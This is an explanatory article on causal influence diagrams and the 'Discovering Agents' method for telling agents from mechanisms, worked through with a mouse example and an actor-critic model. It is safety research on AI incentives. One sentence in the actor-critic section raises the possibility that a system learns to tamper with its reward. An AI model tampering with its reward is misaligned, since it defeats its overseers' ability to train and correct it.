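# Telling agents from mechanisms in causal models of reinforcement learning

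## What are an actor-critic system and a causal diagram of one?

Actor-critic methods are a family of algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward. One component, the actor, selects actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward those actions bring. AI safety researchers draw causal diagrams of these systems to work out what a trained system has an incentive to influence, and the answer depends on how they draw the actor. Suppose the critic is the only agent in the diagram and the actor is a fixed mechanism, meaning that the way it responds to its inputs does not adapt to the consequences of its output. The standard test then finds no incentive to influence the reward, but that conclusion does not follow if the actor is also an agent.

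The finding of no incentive looks wrong because people build these systems to obtain reward. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) attributes the error to how the diagram was drawn. The paper credits the example to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and its argument uses terms from causal modelling and game theory.

### Causal models and influence diagrams

A structural causal model consists of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from its direct causes, called its parents, and its own random noise. The rule is written V = f(parents of V, noise), where the noise stands for everything the modeller has left out. An arrow runs from one variable to another whenever the second one's rule depends on the first. The arrows between ordinary variables never form a loop, so anyone who knows the noise can compute all the values in order, causes before effects.

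Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and makes a choice, D, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position, X, matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility, U, is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is a chain, D → X → U, where the noise in X represents whether the mouse slips and the noise in U represents where the cheese is.

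An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. For example, an experimenter performs the intervention do(X = right) by picking the mouse up and putting it down on the right-hand square. The ice no longer affects where the mouse ends up, and the mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.9 whatever it chose. D keeps its value because the effects of an intervention travel only along the arrows. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a substantive claim that one variable does not depend directly on another. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that answers questions about the weather. They draw no arrow from the sunshine to the training objective because the developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly.

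So far the mouse's choice is a variable like any other. An influence diagram sorts the variables into kinds:

- Chance nodes, drawn as circles, are parts of the environment with a known rule. The mouse's position is one.
- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, also have a known rule. The agent maximises the expected value of their sum.
- Decision nodes, drawn as squares, come without a rule. The agent has to supply it.

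The rule that the agent supplies is its decision rule. It maps whatever the agent can observe, perhaps together with a random draw, to an action, and an arrow into a decision node marks a piece of information that the agent has when it acts. The decision and the decision rule are easy to run together. The decision is what the mouse does on one occasion, while the decision rule is the standing pattern that produces it. (An agent with several decisions has a rule for each, and the whole set is its policy.)

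Once a decision rule is fixed, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model again, and expected utility can be calculated. The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its rule is to go left, go right or choose randomly between them with some fixed probability. It finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left, so the optimal rule is to go right.

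A diagram of this kind for one agent is a causal influence diagram. A game graph extends it to any number of agents, with a colour for each agent's decisions and utilities. The modeller chooses how many agents to include, at least at first. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) presents a military deterrence scenario both ways. In the influence diagram, the state that issues the threat makes a decision, and its adversary's attack is a chance node, which means it happens with a certain probability given the threat. In the multi-agent version, the attack is a decision node and the adversary has its own utility. If the payoffs changed, the adversary in the multi-agent version might choose differently, whereas in the influence diagram the probability of an attack given the threat would stay the same.

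### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A single agent's optimal decision rule is the one with the highest expected utility. When there are two agents, the best rule for one depends on what the other does, so game theory uses the concept of a best response. This is a decision rule that maximises an agent's expected utility while everyone else's rules stay fixed. Write EU(own rule, others' rules) for an agent's expected utility. A rule r is a best response to the others' rules s if EU(r, s) ≥ EU(r', s) for every alternative rule r'.

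A simplified version of the deterrence scenario by Vonk and colleagues illustrates the idea with numbers. The deterrer either commits to retaliation or bluffs, and the adversary either attacks or holds back, with neither observing the other's choice. If the adversary attacks, both sides get −1000 when the deterrer has committed, but a bluffing deterrer gets −1 and the adversary gets 1. If the adversary holds back, a committed deterrer gets 1 and the adversary gets −1, while a bluff leaves both at 0. The deterrer's best response is therefore to bluff if the adversary attacks and to commit if it holds back.

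A Nash equilibrium is a set of decision rules, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own rule alone. The deterrence game has two such equilibria without randomisation. In one, the deterrer commits and the adversary holds back, and in the other, the deterrer bluffs and the adversary attacks. The definition doesn't determine which one the agents play, although the deterrer much prefers the first. Kenton and colleagues use a stricter version, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires a Nash equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game as well as in the whole.

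An agent that plays a best response treats the other agents' rules as fixed, even when they would adapt if it changed its own. This limitation matters for the actor and the critic.

### The instrumental control incentive

An optimal decision usually changes many things, most of which don't affect the agent's utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the instrumental control incentive to pick out the ones that do. This is a single agent's incentive to influence a variable as a means to its utility.

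The definition rests on a thought experiment. Let the agent act optimally, but let one variable X take the value it would have had under some other decision d, and leave all the other effects of the decision alone. If expected utility now differs from what it was, then the agent's control over X matters to it. Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal decision rule,

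E[U with X as it would be under d | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes].

For the mouse, the right-hand side is 0.70, the value of going right. For the left-hand side, the choice is still "right", but the mouse is placed where it would have ended up had it chosen left, slips included. It then finds the cheese with probability 0.30. The two numbers differ, so the mouse has an instrumental control incentive on its position.

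Isolating one effect of a decision takes more care when the decision affects the outcome in several ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. A post affects clicks directly, because some posts are more tempting than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. To isolate the indirect effect, the researchers imagine showing one post to a user who holds the opinions that a different post would have produced, and ask whether the expected number of clicks would change.

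The graph alone can be enough to rule out an incentive, without these calculations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal influence diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram, the user's opinions after seeing the post lie on such a path. The user's original opinions affect clicks but aren't on such a path, because the system chooses the post too late to affect them.

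The two halves of the criterion differ in strength because a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model that fits the graph has it. If there is no path, no model that fits the graph has the incentive, whatever its numbers. A particular model may also lack the incentive when there is a path. For example, if the cheese were equally likely to be on either side, the mouse's diagram would have the same arrows, but every choice would yield 0.5 and the mouse would have no incentive to control its position. A finding of no incentive is therefore the stronger result, and safety arguments tend to rely on it, but it holds only if the diagram is accurate.

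An instrumental control incentive is defined by an inequality, so it shows that influence over a variable X is useful to the agent, but not which way the agent would push X. A recommender with an incentive on the user's opinions, for example, might make them more extreme or more moderate. The graph also doesn't show how strong the incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If every optimal policy changes some variable that has no bearing on utility, that change is a side effect, and there is no instrumental control incentive on the variable.

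Both the definition and the criterion apply only to diagrams with a single decision, and so a single agent, which is the most important restriction here. Neither applies to a game graph with two agents.

### Actor-critic learning

An actor-critic system learns in a loop. The actor takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The critic compares that reward with its estimate and adjusts the estimate to reduce the error. The actor then shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly. Actor-critic algorithms share this structure but differ in what the critic estimates and how the actor uses the estimate.

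In the plain version of the loop, the reward corrects the critic directly and reaches the actor only through the critic's estimates. The critic's objective is to estimate accurately, and the actor's is to get a high rating from the critic. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) starts from the observation that neither component maximises reward on its own, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

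Kenton and colleagues reduce the loop to a single-step model, in which the system acts once and receives one reward. The model has six object-level variables, meaning ordinary variables that take a value in one run of the system. In their game graph, the actor and the critic are both agents.

| Variable | What it stands for | Kind of node | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The action | Decision (actor) | The actor's decision rule |
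| S | The state that follows | Chance | Depends on A |
| R | The reward | Chance | Depends on S |
| Q | The critic's estimates, one number for each possible action | Decision (critic) | The critic's decision rule |
| Y | The critic's estimate for the action taken | Utility (actor) | Y = Q(A) |
| W | The critic's accuracy | Utility (critic) | W = −(R − Y)^2 |

Q is a vector with one entry for each action, and Q(A) is the entry for the action the actor took. W is the negative of the squared difference between the reward and the critic's estimate, so its maximum is 0, which the critic reaches when its estimate equals the reward.

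The arrows follow from the last column: A → S, S → R, A → Y, Q → Y, R → W and Y → W. Y is both the actor's utility and an input to the critic's utility. (Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows in the single-agent diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, but game graphs allow them.) The action reaches W through the state and the reward, and also through Y. The critic's estimates reach W only through Y, without passing through S or R.

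There is no arrow from Q to A, even though the actor follows its critic. An arrow into a decision node would mean that the actor reads the critic's estimates during the run and uses them to pick an action. In Jørgensen and colleagues' equations, the actor's decision rule alone sets the action, with no input from Q. The critic's estimates have already shaped that rule by then. This dependence is between decision rules, so a graph of object-level variables cannot show it.

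### The model with numbers

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and two states, 0 and 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.1, and action 1 leads to it with probability 0.6. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and state 0 gives none, so the expected reward of an action is the probability that it leads to state 1.

An accurate critic then outputs Q = (0.1, 0.6). To see why the entry for action 1 is 0.6, suppose the actor takes that action and the critic's estimate for it is y. The reward is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so the critic's expected utility is −[0.6 × (1 − y)^2 + 0.4 × y^2]. This is −0.40 at y = 1 and −0.25 at y = 0.5. Its maximum is −0.24, at y = 0.6, which is the average reward. The critic cannot do better because the reward is random. For action 0, the best estimate is 0.1 and the critic's expected utility is −0.09, which is closer to zero because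 the outcome of that action is easier to predict.

The actor's utility is the entry in Q for the action it takes, which is 0.1 for action 0 and 0.6 for action 1. Its best response is action 1, and the system's expected reward is 0.6.

These two rules form a Nash equilibrium, because the actor cannot raise Y by switching to action 0 and the critic cannot raise W by changing its estimates. As in the deterrence game, this equilibrium is not the only one. The critic's utility depends only on its estimate for the action that the actor takes, so if the actor always takes action 0, an error in the critic's estimate for the other action does not lower its utility. One example is Q = (0.1, 0) with the actor always taking action 0. The critic's estimate for action 0 is as accurate as it can be, and the actor is choosing the action with the higher estimate. Neither can gain by changing its rule alone,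 so the expected reward stays at 0.1. Anyone who has trained such a system will recognise this failure, in which the critic never learns the value of the better action because the actor never tries it.

The figure of 0.6 therefore depends not only on equilibrium but also on the critic being accurate about both actions, including the one the actor does not take. Jørgensen and colleagues build this accuracy into their equations, which set each entry of Q to the true expected reward of its action, whatever the actor does. In practice, the critic can learn the expected reward of each action only if the actor tries every action often enough during training.

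## What makes a component an agent rather than a fixed mechanism?

The game graph of the actor and the critic contains two agents because its modeller drew the action and the critic's estimates as decision nodes. Anyone who doubts that choice needs a test that doesn't take the decision nodes as given. Kenton and colleagues propose one that starts by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

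*Discovering Agents* illustrates its definition of an agent with a firm and a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would probably change that price if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be the best size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Observing each of them once would not distinguish them, because both are well suited to an outcome. The firm is an agent because it would adapt if its behaviour affected the outcome differently, while the rock would not.

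The same idea separates the effects an agent is trying to bring about from those that merely happen. A firm's price may also affect the traffic outside its shop. If the firm would keep the same price however strongly prices affected traffic, the effect on traffic is incidental.

The firm has to learn that its customers have changed before it can respond, so the definition applies to systems that have a chance to adapt. A thermostat or a trained policy with frozen parameters doesn't adapt by itself, so whether it counts as an agent depends on whether the modeller includes the process that produced it. The definition also needs a list of variables. According to the abstract of the 2023 journal version, republished as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

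### Mechanism variables

To formalise the definition, a causal model has to represent changes in how the world works. In an ordinary structural causal model, the rule that links a variable to its parents is not part of the graph. Kenton and colleagues add these rules to the graph as variables. Every object-level variable V gets exactly one mechanism variable, ~V, which determines how V depends on its object-level parents. The enlarged graph is called a mechanised causal graph.

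The mouse from the previous section has three mechanism variables:

- ~X is the iciness of the floor, or the probability p = 0.75 that the mouse doesn't slip.
- ~U is the distribution of the cheese, or the probability q = 0.9 that it is on the right.
- ~D is the mouse's decision rule.

The object-level arrows D → X → U stay the same, and each mechanism variable has an arrow to the object-level variable it governs. Arrows can also run from one mechanism variable to another, and these reveal agency. For example, ~U → ~D means that the mouse's decision rule depends on where the cheese tends to be.

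Much work on causality assumes that there are no arrows between mechanisms. Under this principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism does not change the others. In the standard example, countries differ in altitude, but the same physical law relates altitude to air temperature in all of them. Kenton and colleagues point out that an agent's decision rule violates this principle, because it changes when the mechanisms that matter to the agent change.

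The arrow ~U → ~D runs from a consequence back to the choice that leads to it because earlier payoffs influence later choices. Kenton and colleagues show this with a bandit algorithm, a simple learner that repeatedly picks an option, such as a slot machine, and receives a payoff. Its decision rule in round two depends on the payoff in round one, and that payoff depends on how the machines work. In a graph of both rounds, a path therefore runs from the payoff mechanism in round one, through the payoff, to the decision rule in round two. The researchers then leave the first round's choice and payoff out of the graph, which turns the path into a direct arrow between mechanisms. Finally, they merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, which gives ~U → ~D.

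This derivation is also relevant to an objection Ryan Carey raised in a comment on the forum post announcing Kenton and colleagues' paper. Carey argued that the definition works only once somebody has sorted the variables of a physical system into object-level variables and mechanisms, and that there may be no correct way to do so. Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed that the method relies on this division. He replied that a repeated game provides a natural one, in which whatever varies from round to round is object-level and whatever governs all the rounds is a mechanism.

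Unlike object-level arrows, mechanism arrows can form a loop. In the deterrence game, the deterrer's best rule depends on the adversary's rule and vice versa, so the graph has both ~D₁ → ~D₂ and ~D₂ → ~D₁. A model with a loop may have no solution, one solution or several, just as a game may have several equilibria. Kenton and colleagues assume exactly one solution in their proofs.

### One-off and lasting interventions

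With two layers of variables, an experimenter can intervene in two ways. An object-level intervention sets the value of V in a single run and leaves ~V unchanged. A mechanism intervention changes ~V for every run, so that agents have time to notice and adapt.

Suppose the mouse has played the same game many times and has settled into going right. Moving it to another square once, as in the previous section, is an object-level intervention and leaves its decision rule unchanged. Putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten from now on is a mechanism intervention, and the mouse learns to go left. The experimenter measures a mechanism by watching many runs after the learning has settled, though an exact measurement would take infinitely many.

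*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) draws the same distinction in terms of timing. Interventions on mechanism variables are pre-policy, meaning they happen before the agents select their policies, while interventions on object-level variables are post-policy and happen afterwards. Real cases can fall in between, since one agent may know of an intervention that another doesn't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to these cases by letting each agent decide based on the interventions it can see.

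The distinction assumes that an agent doesn't revise its decision rule in the middle of a run. Roman Leventov, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post by Kenton and colleagues, called this assumption dangerous for agents that can reflect and plan, because a person may change policy after a single event. A modeller can address this only for events they have thought to include, by drawing an arrow from each event to the decision. The agent's reaction then becomes part of its decision rule, which already specifies what to do after each observation.

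### Terminal edges

An arrow into ~D shows that the mouse adapts to something, but not what the mouse wants, because it adapts to the ice as well as to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues tell ends from means by cutting variables off from their effects and checking whether the mouse still adapts.

Cutting a variable off means changing the mechanism of each of its direct effects so that those effects ignore their object-level parents. The change has to be a mechanism intervention, because the agent must be able to learn that the connection has gone. An arrow ~W → ~V between mechanism variables is then a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

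1. ~V still responds to ~W after the experimenter has cut W off from its direct effects.
2. ~V no longer responds to ~W after the experimenter has cut V off from its direct effects.

Under the first condition, W matters for its own sake, because the system still adapts to W when W has no effects. Under the second, V adapts because of its effects, since the adaptation stops when V has none.

The mouse example illustrates the conditions. The mouse finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) if it goes right, and with one minus that probability if it goes left. The first probability minus the second is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the mouse should go right when p and q are both above or both below one half, and left when one is above and the other below. The table gives the probabilities under seven lasting arrangements.

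| Lasting arrangement | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese moved: p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice changed: p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Choice cut off (someone always carries the mouse to the right), q = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No difference |
| Choice cut off in the same way, q = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No difference |
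| Position cut off (cheese turns up half the time wherever the mouse is), p = 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No difference |
| Position cut off in the same way, p = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No difference |

The first three rows establish the arrows. Moving the cheese changes the best rule from right to left, so there is an arrow ~U → ~D. Changing the ice does the same, so there is an arrow ~X → ~D. Small changes would not have been enough. With p = 0.6, for instance, going right still gives the mouse a 0.58 chance of cheese, so its rule would stay the same.

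The first arrow to check is the one from the cheese, ~U → ~D. U has no effects in the graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse's response to the moved cheese meets the first condition. For the second condition, the experimenter cuts off the effects of the mouse's choice by always carrying the mouse to the right-hand square. Moving the cheese now changes the mouse's chance of getting it from 0.90 to 0.10, but the mouse can do nothing about this and has no reason to change its rule. Both conditions hold, so ~U → ~D is a terminal edge.

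The arrow from the ice fails the first condition. When the cheese turns up half the time wherever the mouse is, changing the ice doesn't affect the mouse's chance of getting cheese, and the mouse stops adapting to the change. The mouse therefore cares about its position only because position affects its chance of getting cheese.

*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, describes a terminal edge by roughly the first condition alone. The second condition excludes physical side effects. Suppose the device that places the cheese gives off heat, so that moving the cheese also melts some of the ice. The mechanism of the mouse's position would then respond to the mechanism of the cheese, and would still respond if the mouse's position had no influence on whether it found cheese. The ice doesn't melt in order to achieve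 anything, and the second condition prevents the test from treating the mouse's position as a decision.

### From experiments to a game graph

Two algorithms implement this reasoning. Algorithm 1 takes the results of interventions and, in four steps, produces a mechanised causal graph with its terminal edges marked.

1. For each ordered pair of variables W and V, hold all the other variables fixed, vary W, and see whether V responds. If V responds under any setting of the others, draw an arrow W → V.
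2. Check that the result is a mechanised causal graph. Each object-level variable must have exactly one mechanism variable pointing to it, and no arrow may run from an object-level variable to a mechanism.
3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, ~W → ~V, cut W off from its direct effects and vary ~W again. If ~V responds under any setting of the other mechanisms, mark the arrow as terminal.
4. Cut V off from its direct effects and vary ~W once more. If ~V still responds under any setting, remove the mark.

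The first step holds the other variables fixed to separate direct effects from indirect ones. The mouse's choice affects whether it finds cheese, but only through its position. When the experimenter fixes the position and varies the choice, the chance of finding cheese stays the same, so the algorithm draws no arrow D → U. Holding variables fixed also helps with games that have several equilibria. The experimenter fixes every other agent's decision rule while testing one agent's, so the outcome doesn't depend on which equilibrium the agents would otherwise have reached.

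Algorithm 2 builds the game graph from the terminal edges. For every terminal edge ~W → ~V, it labels V a decision and W a utility. It labels the remaining variables chance nodes and keeps the object-level edges unchanged. It then assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through a chain.

In the mouse example, the only terminal edge is ~U → ~D, so the choice is a decision, finding the cheese is a utility, the position is a chance node, and there is one agent. This matches the diagram assumed in the previous section.

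The grouping rule matters more when an agent makes several decisions. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a system that Langlois and Everitt described in 2021, in which a human can override an agent's decisions before they take effect. The agent decides twice and has a single utility, so terminal edges run from that utility's mechanism to both decision rules, and Algorithm 2 assigns both decisions to one agent. The mechanised graph also has an arrow from the override mechanism to the agent's first decision rule, which means the agent's policy depends on how the human would override its decisions. The game graph doesn't show this dependence.

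The rock's size affects the flow of water, but widening the pipe doesn't change the rock's size, so no arrow runs into the mechanism for its size. Because the graph has no terminal edges, Algorithm 2 returns an ordinary causal graph with no agents.

If a definition required only optimal behaviour, the rock could count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that any variable counts as an agent playing a best response if the modeller gives it a constant utility, because every possible rule then maximises that utility. Describing the rock this way would not lead to false predictions, but it would not help predict anything either. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues' definition does not need this extra condition, because a system that never adapts has no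 incoming terminal edges.

A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, from a game graph to the mechanised graph it implies. It draws an arrow from ~V to an agent's decision rule whenever a change in how V works could alter the agent's best rule. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and the decision can affect V by a path that doesn't pass through another of those utilities. A modeller can use this algorithm to derive predictions about adaptation from a hand-drawn diagram, then check them against the system.

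Running all the experiments would be laborious. In the forum discussion, Zachary Kenton, the paper's first author, estimated that the time grows with the square of the number of variables. The mouse example has six variables, which make 30 ordered pairs. But the estimate appears to count only pairs. To conclude that an arrow is absent, the published algorithm has to try every setting of the variables it holds fixed, and the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of those variables.

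Leventov's deeper worry was that nobody can intervene on some mechanisms. He argued that such a mechanism, if it can be observed only through its object-level variable, is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination". Everitt answered that the experiments matter mainly because someone could run them in principle, which gives claims about agents a definite meaning. The worry is more serious for a human's preferences than for a reinforcement learning system in a simulator, where the experimenter can rewrite the environment and retrain the system. When the modeller knows how the system works, as with the mouse, a thought experiment is often enough.

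### When the procedure gives the right answer

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions.

1. **Agents match connected groups.** Take only the decisions and utilities, and link each decision to those of the same agent's utilities that it can affect without going through another of them. Each connected group must then be exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility.
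2. **Agents respond optimally.** After any combination of mechanism interventions, every agent plays a best response in every situation that it might face. This requires agents to be competent and to be able to learn about the interventions.
3. **Agents break ties consistently.** If several decision rules are equally good in every situation, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order.
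4. **Only decisions have incoming terminal edges.** Other mechanisms may respond to one another, but not in the way that meets both conditions.
5. **Experimenters can set any mechanism freely.** They can make a variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function, or give it any constant value if it has no parents.

The first assumption reflects a limit on what experiments can show. If an agent's decisions fell into two unconnected groups, it could make the decisions in each group without considering the other, and no experiment could distinguish it from two separate agents. The third assumption prevents meaningless changes from looking like preferences. A mouse that someone always carries to the right has nothing at stake in its choice. If it changed its choice at random just as the experimenter moved the cheese, the second condition would appear to fail, and the algorithm would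 miss a real decision.

If the real system is a game that satisfies all five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns its exact game graph, including the arrows, the node types and the grouping into agents (Theorem 1).

The proof that the algorithms find every decision uses an experiment that the mouse example can illustrate. If the ice is removed, so that the mouse always ends up where it chooses to go, the mouse goes right when the cheese is always on the right and left when it is always on the left. In general, Assumption 1 guarantees a path from each decision to one of the agent's utilities, and Assumption 5 lets the experimenter turn that path into a chain of perfect copies, so that the utility is 1 for one choice and 0 for the other. An optimal agent picks the choice that yields 1. When the experimenter reverses the utility, the agent reverses its choice, which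 reveals the arrow. When the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all decision rules become equally good, and the tie-breaking rule keeps the agent from switching, so the arrow stays terminal.

To see why only utilities have outgoing terminal edges, suppose that W isn't one of an agent's utilities. The experimenter cuts W off from its direct effects and fixes every mechanism except ~W and the agent's own rule. Changing ~W then can't affect the agent's utility, so an optimal agent with consistent tie-breaking doesn't change its rule, and W gets no outgoing terminal edge.

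The theorem also guarantees that the algorithms never label a non-decision as a decision. This follows almost directly from Assumption 4, which states that non-decisions have no incoming terminal edges. The proof therefore largely assumes, rather than shows, that a non-agent cannot pass the test.

Weaker conditions are enough if the modeller only wants to find decisions. The model must include the agent's utility or some variable on the path from the decision to the utility, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Mechanism interventions that change the agent's optimal policy must be available, and the experimenter must carry them out in a way that lets the agent respond. Under these conditions, Algorithm 2 identifies the decision, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions or get the utility wrong. If the model of the mouse left out the cheese,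 for example, the position would have no effects left to cut, so the algorithm would label the position as the utility.

### Two systems that the procedure gets wrong

Kenton and colleagues regard Assumption 1 as the most restrictive of the five, and they give two examples that break it in different ways.

The first is the assistance game, a model of a robot that helps a human whose preferences it has to infer. The human and the robot each make two decisions. The human knows the preferences, but the robot sees only what the human does. All four decisions affect a single utility, which the human and the robot share. Algorithm 1 finds terminal edges from the mechanism of the shared utility to all four decision rules, which the researchers consider correct. But these edges connect everything into one group, so Algorithm 2 identifies one agent instead of two.

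The merged agent would be strange because it would know the human's preferences when making the human's decisions but not when making the robot's. Kenton and colleagues suggest that sufficient recall might help determine whether a group of decisions belongs to one agent or several. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between its decision rules form no loop, so that it can work out the rules one after another. A group of decisions that fails this condition may therefore involve more than one agent. Kenton and colleagues leave the idea for future work, and for now the procedure can't distinguish a team with a common goal from one individual.

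In the second example, the procedure misses one of two agents, whose decision affects its own utility only through how the other agent adapts. In one such game, Anna and Ben each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Ben gets 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Anna gets 1 if Ben chooses heads and 0 if he chooses tails. Her own choice has no effect on her payoff in any single round, so no path leads from her decision to her utility.

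If Ben's rule stays fixed, every rule Anna could adopt gives her the same payoff. She plays best responses and breaks ties consistently, so she keeps the same rule whatever her payoff rewards. Algorithm 1 therefore finds no terminal edge into her decision rule, and Algorithm 2 labels both her decision and her utility as chance nodes. But the algorithms correctly identify Ben as an agent.

Yet if Anna always chooses heads, Ben learns to choose heads as well, and she gets 1 in every round. In the mechanised graph, this influence runs from Anna's decision rule to Ben's decision rule, then to Ben's choice and then to Anna's utility. To use it, Anna needs first-mover reasoning, which means choosing a decision rule while expecting the other agents to adapt to it. If she reasoned this way, she would switch to tails if her payoff came to depend on Ben choosing tails. She would then fit the informal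 definition of an agent, because she would change her policy when its consequences changed.

The experiments would also miss this more strategic Anna. Her decision rule can affect her payoff only through Ben's adaptation, and Algorithm 1 holds Ben's decision rule fixed while it varies the mechanism of her payoff. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence their utility through their decision rules in this way, and how to extend Algorithm 2 to identify them.

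## What does the test say about the actor and the critic?

Kenton and colleagues apply their test to the actor and the critic to answer an objection from Paul Christiano. In a private communication in 2019, he questioned whether causal influence diagrams are reliable for drawing conclusions about incentives, because an apparently reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system leads to a conclusion that looks false.

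### The diagram with one agent

The diagram keeps the variables and arrows of the single-step model but has only one agent, the critic, whose decision is Q and whose utility is W. The actor's choice, A, becomes a chance node like the state and the reward. Y, which is no longer anyone's utility, also becomes a chance node.

Because only one decision remains, the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues applies. The only directed path from Q to W is Q → Y → W. The state S and the reward R lie on a separate path, A → S → R → W, and no arrow runs from Q to A, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on either S or R.

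The definition gives the same result with numbers. Suppose the actor always takes action 1, the critic's best estimate for that action is 0.6, and the critic's expected utility is −0.24. If the critic had output (0.1, 0) instead, the reward in this diagram would have been the same, so giving the reward that counterfactual value leaves the expected utility at −0.24. Giving Y its counterfactual value changes it from 0.6 to 0 and lowers the expected utility to −0.60. The critic has an incentive on Y but none on S or R.

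Someone might reasonably draw the critic as an agent and the actor as a chance node. Only the critic's utility depends on the reward, so the critic seems the natural place to look for an incentive to influence the reward. The actor follows the critic's ratings, so it looks like a component that carries out instructions. A also has no parents, and within a single run a chance node with a fixed probability for each action describes it correctly.

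The conclusion looks wrong because retraining would move the system to action 0 if that became the better way to earn reward. Kenton and colleagues say that the system is trying to influence the state and the reward "in an intuitive and practical sense", which is a judgement rather than a result. The error is also dangerous because someone who accepted the finding might stop checking whether the system could learn to tamper with its reward.

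### Which rules respond to which

To run the test, the experimenter needs the mechanism variables of the model:

- ~S is the pair (0.1, 0.6), the probability of state 1 after each action.
- ~R is the pair (0, 1), the probability of a reward in each state.
- ~Q is the critic's decision rule. The critic observes nothing during the run, so its rule is simply the two estimates that it outputs.
- ~A is the actor's decision rule, which is at first to take action 1.
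- ~Y and ~W are the formulas for the two utilities, Y = Q(A) and W = −(R − Y)^2.

Suppose the experimenter permanently changes ~S so that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.1. Action 0 is now better, with an expected reward of 0.7 against 0.6 for action 1. But if the experimenter also holds the critic at its old estimates, (0.1, 0.6), the actor keeps choosing action 1, which still has the higher estimate. When the critic's estimates are held fixed at any values, changing ~S doesn't affect the actor, because ~S doesn't enter the formula for Y, so there is no arrow ~S → ~A.

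The critic does respond to the change. The experimenter must hold the actor at action 0 to see this, because an actor that only takes action 1 never produces the outcomes that have changed. If the critic kept its estimate of 0.1 for action 0, its expected utility would be −0.57. Its best estimate is now 0.7, which gives −0.21. This establishes the arrow ~S → ~Q.

The remaining link is from the critic to the actor. When the experimenter changes the estimates from (0.1, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.6) and holds everything else fixed, the actor switches to action 0, so there is an arrow ~Q → ~A. If both components can adapt, and the actor tries both actions often enough during training, the two arrows form a chain, ~S → ~Q → ~A. The critic's estimates then change to (0.7, 0.6), the actor switches, and the system's expected reward rises to 0.7.

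A change in ~R has the same kind of effect. If state 0 gave the reward instead of state 1, the accurate estimates would be (0.9, 0.4), and the actor would again end up taking action 0. The actor adapts to the state and the reward only through the critic.

There can also be an arrow in the other direction, ~A → ~Q, because the critic only needs to be accurate about the action the actor takes. The two decision rules then form a loop, which is how the system can get stuck on the worse action. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the loop by assuming a critic that is accurate about both actions. They can then calculate ~Q first and ~A second, and there is exactly one solution.

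### The two terminal edges

These arrows show that both rules adapt, but not what they adapt for. To find out, the experimenter changes the two utilities.

To test the actor, the experimenter reverses the sign of Y, so that Y = −Q(A), and holds the critic at (0.1, 0.6). To test the critic, the experimenter shifts the target in W from R to R + 0.2 and holds the actor at action 1. The table gives the expected utilities before and after each change, and then with the decision cut off from its effects.

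| Component | Lasting arrangement | Expected utility of two options | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Y = Q(A) | Action 0: 0.1; action 1: 0.6 | Action 1 |
| Actor | Y = −Q(A) | Action 0: −0.1; action 1: −0.6 | Action 0 |
| Actor, cut off | Y is always 0.6 | 0.6 for both actions | No difference |
| Actor, cut off | Y is always −0.6 | −0.6 for both actions | No difference |
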